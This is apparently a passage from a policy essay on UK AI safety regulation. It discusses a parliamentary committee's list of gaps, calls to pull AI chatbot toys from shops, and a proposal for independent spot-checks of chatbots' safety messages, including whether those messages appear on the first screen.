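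In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. The committee also noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. None of the gaps is about interfaces, but a company's statement that its chatbot sends people to doctors is a safety claim, and an independent tester could check it on the screen as well as in the model's output.

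Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that 52 members of the two Houses of Parliament have called for shops to stop selling toys with built-in AI chatbots until there is proof of their safety. This proposal is the closest to ordinary product safety, and it would put the burden of proof on the seller, as the FDA does with many medical devices. That burden is easier to justify for a teddy bear than for a general chatbot, because the toy has a narrow purpose and its users may be too young to understand a warning.

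For chatbots, a lighter arrangement would probably be enough to start with. Companies would publish their automated checks and usability tests in their system cards, and an outside body such as the AI Security Institute would repeat a sample of them without notice. A regulator would ask for a randomized trial only where the use is risky and the cheaper tests leave real doubt. The institute would need a wider remit and a legal right of access, since it currently relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

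The published results should include separate figures for how often the model writes a safety message and how often the first screen shows it. For example, a company might report that its chatbot advised seeing a doctor in 80% of the answers that called for it, and that phone users could see the advice without a click in 35% of those answers. The outside body should keep some of its questions secret so that companies can't tune their screens to the test.
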